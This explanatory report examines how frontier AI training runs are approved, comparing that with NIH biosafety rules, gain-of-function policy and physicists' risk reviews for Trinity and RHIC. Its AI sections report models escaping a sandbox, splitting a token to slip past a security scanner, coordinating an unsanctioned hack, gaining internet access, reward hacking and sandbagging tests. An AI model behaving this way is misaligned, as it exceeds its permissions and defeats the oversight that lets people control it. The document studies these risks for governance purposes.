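# Who approves a risky frontier AI training run, and on what grounds

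## What is decided when a training run is approved

A frontier training run uses data and computing power to produce an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A few companies carry out such runs, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

Until recently, most of the public argument about safety concerned whether a company should release a model it had built. In 2026 attention moved to training itself. OpenAI twice paused frontier training on safety grounds, the first time in the summer, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. In October the AI Security Institute, the British government's model-testing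 body, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

Approving a training run means deciding that it may start or continue despite its risks. Engineers call this a go/no-go decision. Nuclear operators and space agencies have made such decisions for decades, but AI companies are still working out who should make them and on what grounds.

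### The stages of a run

A modern AI model is a large network of simple computing units. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task.

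Post-training then refines the base model. Some of it is further training on chosen examples. The part that matters most for approval is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted toward whatever scored well. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Many RL tasks now involve tools, so the model writes and runs code, opens files and sometimes connects to a network. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A growing share of new capability therefore emerges during a stage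 in which the model takes actions as well as learning from text.

During a training run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. A checkpoint lets the run resume after a fault. It is also a working model that staff can test or use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, defined internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. They expected a growing number of the most advanced systems to stay inside their companies, some perhaps for as long as they are in use. A rule that applies only at release would not cover systems that are never released.

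### Where a go/no-go decision can fall

There are at least five places in this process where someone could say yes or no:

- The plan. Before the run begins, the developer settles its size, its data, the tools the model will have and the tests it will face. Changes are cheap at this point, but there is no model to examine, so the grounds can only be forecasts and experience with earlier models.
- The start. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, took deployment as their main example of a decision that needs a written safety argument, and mentioned the beginning of a training run as another.
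- A checkpoint. Now there is a model to test, and the question is whether to go on training it.
- A change of stage, above all the move from pretraining to RL, or from RL without tools to RL with them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run.
- First internal use, when employees, or other AI systems, begin to rely on the model for real work.

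Most of the written rules cover the later decisions on this list, which concern deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats accepting risk in frontier AI as a deployment decision, meaning a decision to release models, applications or services. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally". An earlier exception was the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which required safeguards during development, whatever the release plans, once a model reached the "Critical" threshold, the higher of its two levels of dangerous ability. By November 2026, OpenAI had divided its safeguards into three phases in *Managing frontier AI risk*: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

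### Why a run can do harm before release

During pretraining alone, a network only processes examples and has no means of acting on the world. Once a model has tools, it can harm people outside the company even if nobody outside can use it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, not a training run. Tests of an unreleased model can be as hazardous as the training steps between them, so an approval that covers only the training steps is incomplete.

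Smaller cases show the mechanism more clearly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal trial of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model had to improve on the results of a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions to post to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox (the closed-off computing environment around it) should have made this impossible, and earlier models had given up, but this one spent about an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then posted.

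In another task, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Neither episode was a disaster, but in both the model was pursuing an ordinary assigned task, and no hostile user was involved.

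In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI already regarded frontier RL runs and internal deployments as its highest-risk work, because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. But it acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools.

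Theft is a separate hazard that begins once the weights are worth stealing, which may be well before training ends. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* lists protecting model weights among the purposes of the company's security design. A developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them, and others can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. A thief could do the same, possibly with a model that its developer had judged too dangerous to publish.

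Training may also produce abilities or aims that nobody wanted. A run is meant to make the model more capable, but skill at finding flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. Unwanted aims can arise because RL strengthens whatever earns a high score, which is not always what the designers had in mind. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the score without achieving the intended result, and a model that has learned to cheat on its tasks may also cheat in other settings. OpenAI noted in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development "may not yet have completed safety and alignment training". The version inside the laboratory can therefore be less well behaved than the one the public eventually gets.

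The last hazard is that a model may help to build its successor. Developers increasingly rely on their most capable models for engineering and AI research, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes. That work can include writing the software that trains the next model and preparing its training data. Stix and colleagues worried that a scheming model could use this work to gain access and resources, and that people might not notice. By scheming, they mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers did not intend. The scenario is hypothetical, but it matters for approval because mistakenly approving one run could damage the evidence used to decide on the next.

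### How a run differs from a launch or a laboratory experiment

A training run lasts for months, and unlike a rocket launch, its operators can halt it partway and later resume from a checkpoint. A wrong decision to start therefore need not be final, although stopping will not undo harm already done outside the laboratory. However, a single approval at the start covers months in which circumstances can change.

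The assumptions behind an approval can change after it is given. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level of ability in cybersecurity. The company already required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. From that date, OpenAI reported, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. Many Astra workloads then had to wait until engineers could move them into more secure environments. Someone who had approved the work in the spring would have relied on assumptions that no longer held in August, even though the decision was not a mistake when it was made.

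The results of a training run are also partly unpredictable, more so than those of a laboratory experiment with a familiar organism and a fixed protocol, though some biology experiments share the problem. New capabilities sometimes emerge without warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI's existing evaluations, for example, had not captured the failures that its long-running model showed in internal use. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

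Approval at the start of a run can therefore settle little by itself. It needs conditions under which it lapses, or fixed points at which someone must renew it.

### Five kinds of authority

"Who approved this?" is an ambiguous question because several people, possibly with quite different powers, may have taken part in the decision.

An adviser makes a recommendation, which the decision-maker is free to reject. An approver gives the permission without which the activity may not go ahead. Accepting risk is a further step, in which somebody judges that the danger remaining after all the precautions is tolerable and agrees to answer for that judgment. A manager might approve a run because every required test is complete, even though nobody has accepted the remaining risk. Frontier models pose an added difficulty because much of this danger falls on people outside the company, who have no part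 in accepting it.

A veto lets one person stop an activity even if everyone else disagrees. Someone with a veto over a training run can block it but cannot order one. An overseer watches how other people decide and can hold them accountable, usually without making the initial decision.

OpenAI's rules contain most of these roles. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The September 2026 training guidelines added a veto for each of the senior leaders who review the safety argument for a run, according to 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

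Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the argument about the run, and an internal or external reviewer examines it before it goes to the decision-makers. They note that a regulator sometimes both reviews the argument and decides. Separating these roles offers little protection when the people who want the run to go ahead fill all of them.

### Four questions to ask of any approval

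The same questions apply to a reactor, a rocket and a training run:

1. Who had authority, and of which kind?
2. What were the grounds? They might be test results, a forecast, a comparison with earlier models, or simply confidence in the team.
3. How did the deciders handle dissent? It matters whether anyone had the job of looking for objections, and whether an objector got an answer from somebody with the power to act on it.
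4. What did they record? Without a record made at the time, nobody can later check the other three answers.

OpenAI's determination about Astra is a fair test of these questions because the company published an unusually full account of it eleven days later. OpenAI outlined its grounds, citing preliminary evidence that the model might meet the Critical threshold, and listed the precautions that followed. It disclosed much less about who had authority, writing "we" throughout and naming no person or committee that made the determination. It did not mention dissent, so a reader cannot tell whether the decision was unanimous or contested. The public record contains the company's summary but not the test results behind it.

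## Deciding which experiments need approval

Biologists have used written rules to decide which experiments need approval since 1976. In the United States, the rules come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of the country's biomedical research, and they assign an experiment to a class before it starts. AI companies classify models by what the models can do. Biology's approach is hard to apply to AI because a biologist usually knows in advance which microbe an experiment will use, whereas a developer may not find out what a model can do until much of the training is over.

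### The six classes of the NIH Guidelines

The current rules are the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, which NIH last revised in April 2024 (NIH, 2024). They cover genetic engineering, meaning work that builds new DNA or RNA or puts it into a cell, virus or organism. Each class of experiment has its own approver and its own rule for when work may start. Every institution under the Guidelines must set up an Institutional Biosafety Committee, called the "local committee" below.

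| Class | Typical work | Who approves | When work may start |
|---|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if that could make disease harder to control | The NIH director and the local committee | After both approve, and after at least 15 days of public comment |
| III-B | Making genes for the most potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the local committee | After both approve |
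| III-C | Putting engineered genetic material into human volunteers | The local committee and any other body with authority | After all of them approve |
| III-D | Most engineering of disease-causing agents, many animal experiments, cultures above 10 liters | The local committee | After it approves |
| III-E | Low-risk work that fits no other class | The local committee | As soon as the scientist files a notice; the committee reviews it later |
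| III-F | Work that NIH has exempted | Nobody | At once |

Some boundaries are numerical. A toxin belongs in III-B if less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight kills half the animals that receive it. Others depend on judgment, such as whether a drug resistance "could compromise the ability to control disease agents". A committee that is unsure about this can ask NIH to decide. NIH can also move an experiment from III-A to III-B if it is equivalent to one the director has already approved, so III-A review is mainly for new cases.

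Most of the work that worries people falls in III-D, where the precautions depend on the microbe's risk group. NIH sorts microbes into four groups, from Risk Group 1, which does not cause disease in healthy adults, to Risk Group 4, which causes serious or lethal disease that doctors usually cannot treat. Laboratories have four matching levels of containment. Putting new genes into a Risk Group 2 microbe usually requires a level 2 laboratory, and putting them into a Risk Group 4 microbe always requires level 4. Scientists can therefore work out most of the required precautions from a published list before applying.

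A committee may not authorize an experiment that the Guidelines do not explicitly cover until NIH has set the containment for it. A scientist also may not modify research that needed approval until the committee has approved the change.

The scheme's weakness is that it applies only to genetic engineering, not to all dangerous experiments. Growing an unmodified natural pathogen falls into none of the six classes, although other federal rules may apply. In August 2026, NIH proposed to close this gap with a draft policy, published in its *Request for Comment* (2026), that would cover natural disease-causing agents as well as engineered ones. According to the comparison table that NIH (2026) published with the draft, a committee could also let one member approve certain low-risk experiments on its behalf, which the present rules forbid. Comments closed on October 19, and the new policy would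 take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

### The committee that approves most experiments

An Institutional Biosafety Committee has at least five members, who together must be able to judge the safety of genetic engineering and its risks to the public. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community. NIH suggests local health officials or people active in environmental causes. Members may not take part in reviewing a project if they work on it, expect to work on it, or have a direct financial interest in it, except to answer the committee's questions.

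The committee can refuse an experiment, and for some animal and plant work it sets the containment level itself. It assesses the laboratory, the procedures and the training of the staff, and it reviews approved research periodically. It must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. It generally cannot lower the containment that the Guidelines specify without NIH's consent, which limits its members' ability to favor a colleague.

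The recorded result of a committee's review can be very brief. On January 13, 2026, Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2026) listed a project called "SARS-CoV-2 Infection" as class III-D-2, Risk Group 2, with level 2 containment and some extra precautions. Seven of the 13 members attended. According to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, NIH requires votes to take place in a meeting with minutes but sets no quorum, so an outside member need not be present. NIH's *Draft IBC Meeting Minutes Template* (2026) recommends that a quorum include at least one outside member.

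Evidence on how well these committees work is patchy, and most of it concerns whether they follow procedure. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed the chairs of all the committees in May 1987 and found that the committees represented a wider mix of scientific disciplines than when they began. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) recounts how Edward Hammond, who ran a group opposed to biological weapons, asked 390 committees for their minutes in 2004. Many universities declined, and some seemed to have no working committee. He recalled that Utah State University, a center of research on potential biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

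Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many of those that replied did not train their members, and many approved research without the full committee. Both practices broke NIH's rules. In the 2010 survey, nearly 30 institutions admitted that they had no formal process for making sure that relevant experiments reached the committee. This last failure matters most for deciding which experiments need approval, because without such a process even an excellent committee may never see a dangerous experiment.

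NIH has intervened at times. Around 2007 it found that Virginia Tech's committee was not functioning properly and made the members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who later chaired the committee, told Undark that researchers there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". He was seeking tenure at the time, and had to tell senior scientists that their work fell short while people of their rank were deciding whether he would get it. He came to think that committees can work if the chair is committed and the university supports them. But NIH does not audit the committees, and Jessica Tucker, a senior official in its Office of Science Policy, told Undark that auditing "isn't really our role as a funder".

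Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has served on its committee for 20 years, thinks the system is badly designed because the institution that wants the research, and the grant that comes with it, also judges whether the research is safe. The rule on conflicts of interest does not prevent this, because it covers a member's own projects and not the employer's. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, replied that an institution has strong reasons not to tolerate a weak committee and that she has rarely seen one. Both could be right about the places they know. Surveys of procedure cannot show how many accidents the committees have prevented, and nobody seems to have measured it.

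Outsiders can at least check more than they used to. In October 2021, Undark asked eight New York institutions for minutes, and none complied for nearly two months. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post approved minutes publicly, as the University of Maine (2025) told its researchers.

### Extra review for dangerous pathogens

The Guidelines began with scientists stopping their own work. In 1974 a panel led by Paul Berg of Stanford University warned in the journal *Science* that some artificial DNA molecules "could prove biologically hazardous", and asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. The next year a group made up almost entirely of senior scientists, with a few lawyers and officials, met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. NIH issued its first Guidelines in 1976, and major scientific organizations then helped defeat a Senate bill that would have given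 the job to an independent commission. The Guidelines are still a condition of funding rather than a law.

Earlier safety rules were designed for accidents with engineered organisms, but by 2011 there was also a concern that publishing research could let others repeat dangerous work. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, saw the results only when the teams were ready to publish. In December 2011 it recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, it voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's.

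These votes were only about what to publish. The viruses already existed, and nobody had asked the board, which could only advise, whether to make them. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary halt that was meant to last 60 days but went on for about a year. The government responded with policies in 2012 and 2014 under which agencies and universities had to look for "dual use research of concern", meaning work that could be misused to cause serious harm. Those policies applied only to 15 listed agents and seven kinds of experiment.

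In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review by a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. A proposal went to the panel only if the funding agency thought the work was reasonably anticipated to produce an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease.

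Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the whole system, reported that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It also reported that the NIH kept funding work with SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause, and that this work never reached the panel. NIH officials have disputed that the Wuhan experiments met the definition. The disagreement was over which experiments needed review, and even a strict panel cannot stop a risky experiment if the people who decide what to refer don't send it.

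A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. Institutions had already drawn up plans to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. But on May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than fourteen months.

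The resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), drops the list of agents. An experiment now counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it escape a vaccine. Federal agencies may not fund such work. Experiments that could produce one of the outcomes fall into a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which an agency may fund once an independent body has reviewed it and made a recommendation.

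The sorting runs through several hands:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the proposal falls in either category and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it may do so, the scientist and a review group of at least five experts at the institution analyze the risks and benefits.
3. A designated official at the institution certifies the application.
4. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for dangerous projects that the scientists missed.
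5. The independent body reviews potential cases, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases each year in which scientists attested that there was nothing to review.

The last step addresses what went wrong after 2017 by giving somebody the power to review cases that were never raised. Penalties include up to five years without federal life sciences funding. Scientists' reactions were mixed, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would complicate the rules. The policy defines "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts would call "non-trivial", which leaves experts plenty of room to disagree.

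NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that flagged projects would stay paused until agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body, steps due in October and November 2026. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity on a government list. A company could therefore train a model on biological data without falling under the policy.

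### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022 a team led by Mohsan Saeed at Boston University posted a paper on a hybrid coronavirus. They had put the Omicron variant's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, on a version of the virus from early in the pandemic. They wanted to know whether the spike was why Omicron caused milder disease. In mice that carried the human receptor for the virus, Omicron killed none, the hybrid killed 80 percent and the early virus killed all.

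Newspapers reported that scientists had made a deadly new Covid strain. The university replied that the team had not made anything more dangerous, because the hybrid was less deadly than the virus it came from. The work had also received unusually thorough local review by American standards. The university's biosafety committee had approved it, and so had the Boston Public Health Commission, which must separately approve research in the city's high-containment laboratories.

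The funder disagreed. Emily Erbelding, an official at the NIH institute that had supported the laboratory, told the news site STAT that the team's grant applications had not described this experiment and its progress reports had not mentioned it. She said NIH would have wanted to discuss beforehand whether the work needed the department's extra review. The university replied that it had no duty to ask, because it had paid for the experiment itself and the NIH grants had only helped to develop tools and methods.

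The two sides agreed on what had happened in the laboratory but disagreed about which virus to compare the hybrid with. The hybrid was much more lethal to mice than Omicron. It was less lethal than the early virus, which was the university's preferred comparison, but it had gained Omicron's ability to evade antibodies from vaccination, so it was not safer than the early virus in every respect. The mouse deaths were also known only after the experiment, while the test under the 2017 policy was what the scientists could reasonably have anticipated. A reassuring result therefore cannot show that they were right not to seek approval.

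The 2026 policy requires any institution that takes federal life sciences money to screen all of its life sciences research, including work it pays for itself, and to report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder every year. But the policy does not specify a baseline for comparison. It refers to enhancing the harm that "the biological agent" does, and for a hybrid of two strains, it is unclear which agent that is.

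### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Frontier AI companies have no equivalent of the list of risk groups. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which company policy calls for stronger safeguards or a new decision. Each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* set High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, while a Critical model lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or carries out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment.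 In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

The High threshold, unlike Critical, requires safeguards only before deployment, so a model could cross it halfway through a run without triggering any new requirements for the training itself. This makes much more sense if the danger comes from customers than if the model can break out of its own test environment. OpenAI's broader training guidelines of September 2026 apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model has scored. This is closer to the NIH's approach, in which the kind of activity determines which rules apply.

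Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied its thresholds to security as well as release. In the May 2025 version, a model crossed the first weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crossed the next if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. Once a model crossed the first threshold, Anthropic had to protect its weights against theft, and it promised to pause training of any equally capable model until that protection was in place. Crossing a threshold lower than OpenAI's Critical could therefore stop a training run. By 2026 Anthropic had redefined its biology and chemistry thresholds to separate help with known weapons from help with novel ones, and had dropped its unconditional promise to pause when safeguards fell behind.

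Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. A model reaches one of the weapons levels if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause extra harm on a severe scale. The company also sets lower alert thresholds so that testing gives it warning before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches a critical level, the company tightens security and reviews the model before release. For abilities in AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company.

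The three schemes are hard to compare because they mix the skill of the user, the novelty of the weapon and the scale of the harm. One model could therefore cross the threshold at one company and not at another. The choice of baseline also matters, as it did in the Boston case. OpenAI measured a novice's gain in biology against the tools available in 2021, so a model can reach High even if it adds nothing to what a rival's model already provides. A company that used the rival's model as its baseline would reach a different conclusion from the same test results.

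Company policies also have a gap that the NIH Guidelines do not. If a model shows a dangerous ability outside the areas a company tracks, it crosses no threshold. Staff can still decide to act, but the policy does not require them to stop while somebody works out the rule. Under the Guidelines, a committee has to wait for NIH when a biologist proposes something they do not cover.

### Classifying a model before it is finished

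A scientist can look up a known virus in NIH's risk groups before working with it, but no such list could exist for untrained models. A model's abilities depend on its data, computing power and later training, and even its developers cannot determine them from the training plan.

The contrast is smaller for the most disputed experiments. Scientists made the hybrid coronavirus because nobody knew exactly how it would behave. The 2026 policy allows for this uncertainty with a duty that lasts as long as the project. If research judged harmless turns out to have the potential for a dangerous outcome, the scientist should halt it, analyze the risks and inform the funder. If it may meet the full definition, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. This makes classification provisional, which is a better model for AI training than the risk groups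 are.

For a training run, the provisional class has to come from a forecast. Developers can train a series of small models, measure how performance improves with computing power, and extend the curve. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that such forecasts can be accurate. The company used runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict the finished model's average error at guessing the next piece of text. It also used runs with at most a thousandth of that computing power to predict the model's success on a set of programming problems.

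A model's error in predicting text is only a loose guide to whether it has dangerous abilities, though. The same report described a task on which larger models had been doing steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Some apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring. If a task has ten steps and the score counts only complete successes, a model can improve at every step for a long time and still score close to zero. Developers can reduce this problem by scoring the steps separately. The results of reinforcement learning are harder to predict, because a small model may never succeed at a task often enough to learn from it. Developers can then infer little from its failure about what a large model will learn.

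Forecasts are therefore more useful for raising a run's class than for lowering it. If the curve points to a dangerous ability, the developer can put safeguards in place before starting, but the developer still has to test when the forecast shows no such ability.

Tests on checkpoints replace part of the forecast with measurement. Under its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. It aimed to set the alarm at the level of ability a model would reach with one-sixth of the effective compute needed for the dangerous level. Suppose a model reaches the alarm level at 10 units and the dangerous level at 60. A test at 9 units would not trigger the alarm, but the next test, at 36, would trigger it before the model reached the dangerous level. If the gap were only threefold,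 the model would reach the dangerous level at 30 units, and the test at 36 would be too late.

The calculation is valid only if the test finds what the model can do. An early checkpoint may follow instructions poorly and fail a task that it could do after a little more training, so testers have to give it some of that training, and suitable tools, before they trust a low score. A model that recognizes a test may also deliberately underperform. In the later stages of training, a new set of tasks or access to a new tool can change what a model does without much extra computation, so a developer who tests only at fixed amounts of compute could miss the change. Such changes need a new classification, much as a biologist has to go back to the committee before modifying an approved experiment.

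## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened

Forecasts and checkpoint tests can suggest what a new model will be able to do, but they don't reveal how likely it is to cause an unprecedented disaster. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires. There are no past cases of the world being destroyed to count, so anyone who approves an experiment that might conceivably destroy it needs other grounds for the decision.

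Physicists have faced this problem at least twice, before the first atomic bomb test and before two large particle colliders opened. The disasters they considered did not happen, but their arguments are still worth studying, partly because critics later found mistakes in some of them.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Two of the project's leaders, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, decided to keep working on the bomb while trying to quantify the risk. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they thought they had no choice, because German scientists might be building a bomb too.

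The calculation compares how fast fusion adds energy to the hot air with how fast the electrons in that air lose energy as radiation, which mostly escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote this up in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched.

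According to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, which only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could produce. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they recommended further work. Their report dates from 1946, the year after the bomb test, so it is a later account of the reasoning, not a document anyone approved beforehand.

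The report contains no probability, but a famous one comes from Compton. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported in *American Weekly* that Compton had resolved to stop if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* instead gives the number as one in three million, nine times smaller.

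The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced the three-in-a-million figure. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he regards the case against ignition as fairly definitive but finds nothing in LA-602 from which to derive a risk estimate. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". As far as Kent knows, Compton never publicly corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton probably did give Buck the figure. If so, Compton thought that a real three-in-a-million chance of ending the world was about the most he could accept in wartime.

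It is also hard to establish who approved the test, code-named Trinity, on July 16, 1945. In Buck's account, Compton made the decision. *Who Approved the Trinity Test* (Anders 1988) recounts that US officials repeatedly assured Congress that President Franklin Roosevelt had approved it, until somebody pointed out that Roosevelt had died before the test. The officials then asked a government historian to investigate. No law yet required a president to approve a weapons test. At the site, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, and Oppenheimer made the final decision to fire, and their main worry that morning was the weather.

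### Colliders and the argument from cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. In 1999, when it was about to open, people asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but also mentioned a different danger, the strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions from the press multiplied, as Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes.

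A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. If one were stable and negatively charged, it could absorb nearby nuclei, grow, and eventually convert the whole Earth into strange matter.

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, commissioned a review from four physicists: Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek. They were well qualified, but Wilczek was reviewing a worry he had helped to publicize. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that the laboratory also had a reason to avoid delay, because a late start could have helped its European rival, CERN.

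Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A strangelet disaster would require four things: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough, the lumps must have negative charge, and the collider must be able to make them. The panel thought each unlikely and saw no reason to delay the collider.

The panel's second argument was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years without causing a catastrophe. One fear was that a violent collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. About 10<sup>47</sup> comparable cosmic-ray collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would make about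 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's collisions by the cosmic-ray collisions gives an upper bound of 2 × 10<sup>-36</sup> on the chance of disaster.

For strangelets the comparison is weaker. Two beams meeting head-on in a collider could leave a strangelet almost at rest. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon would produce a fast-moving one, which might break apart before it could do any harm. Cosmic rays also contain far more iron than gold. The bound that follows from the Moon's survival therefore depends on which lunar collisions count as equivalent to those at RHIC:

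| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent | Upper bound on the chance of disaster over ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, at lower energies | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound |

The more closely cosmic-ray collisions must match the collider's, the less the Moon's survival proves. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row, because theory suggested that lower energies were more likely to make strangelets and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold.

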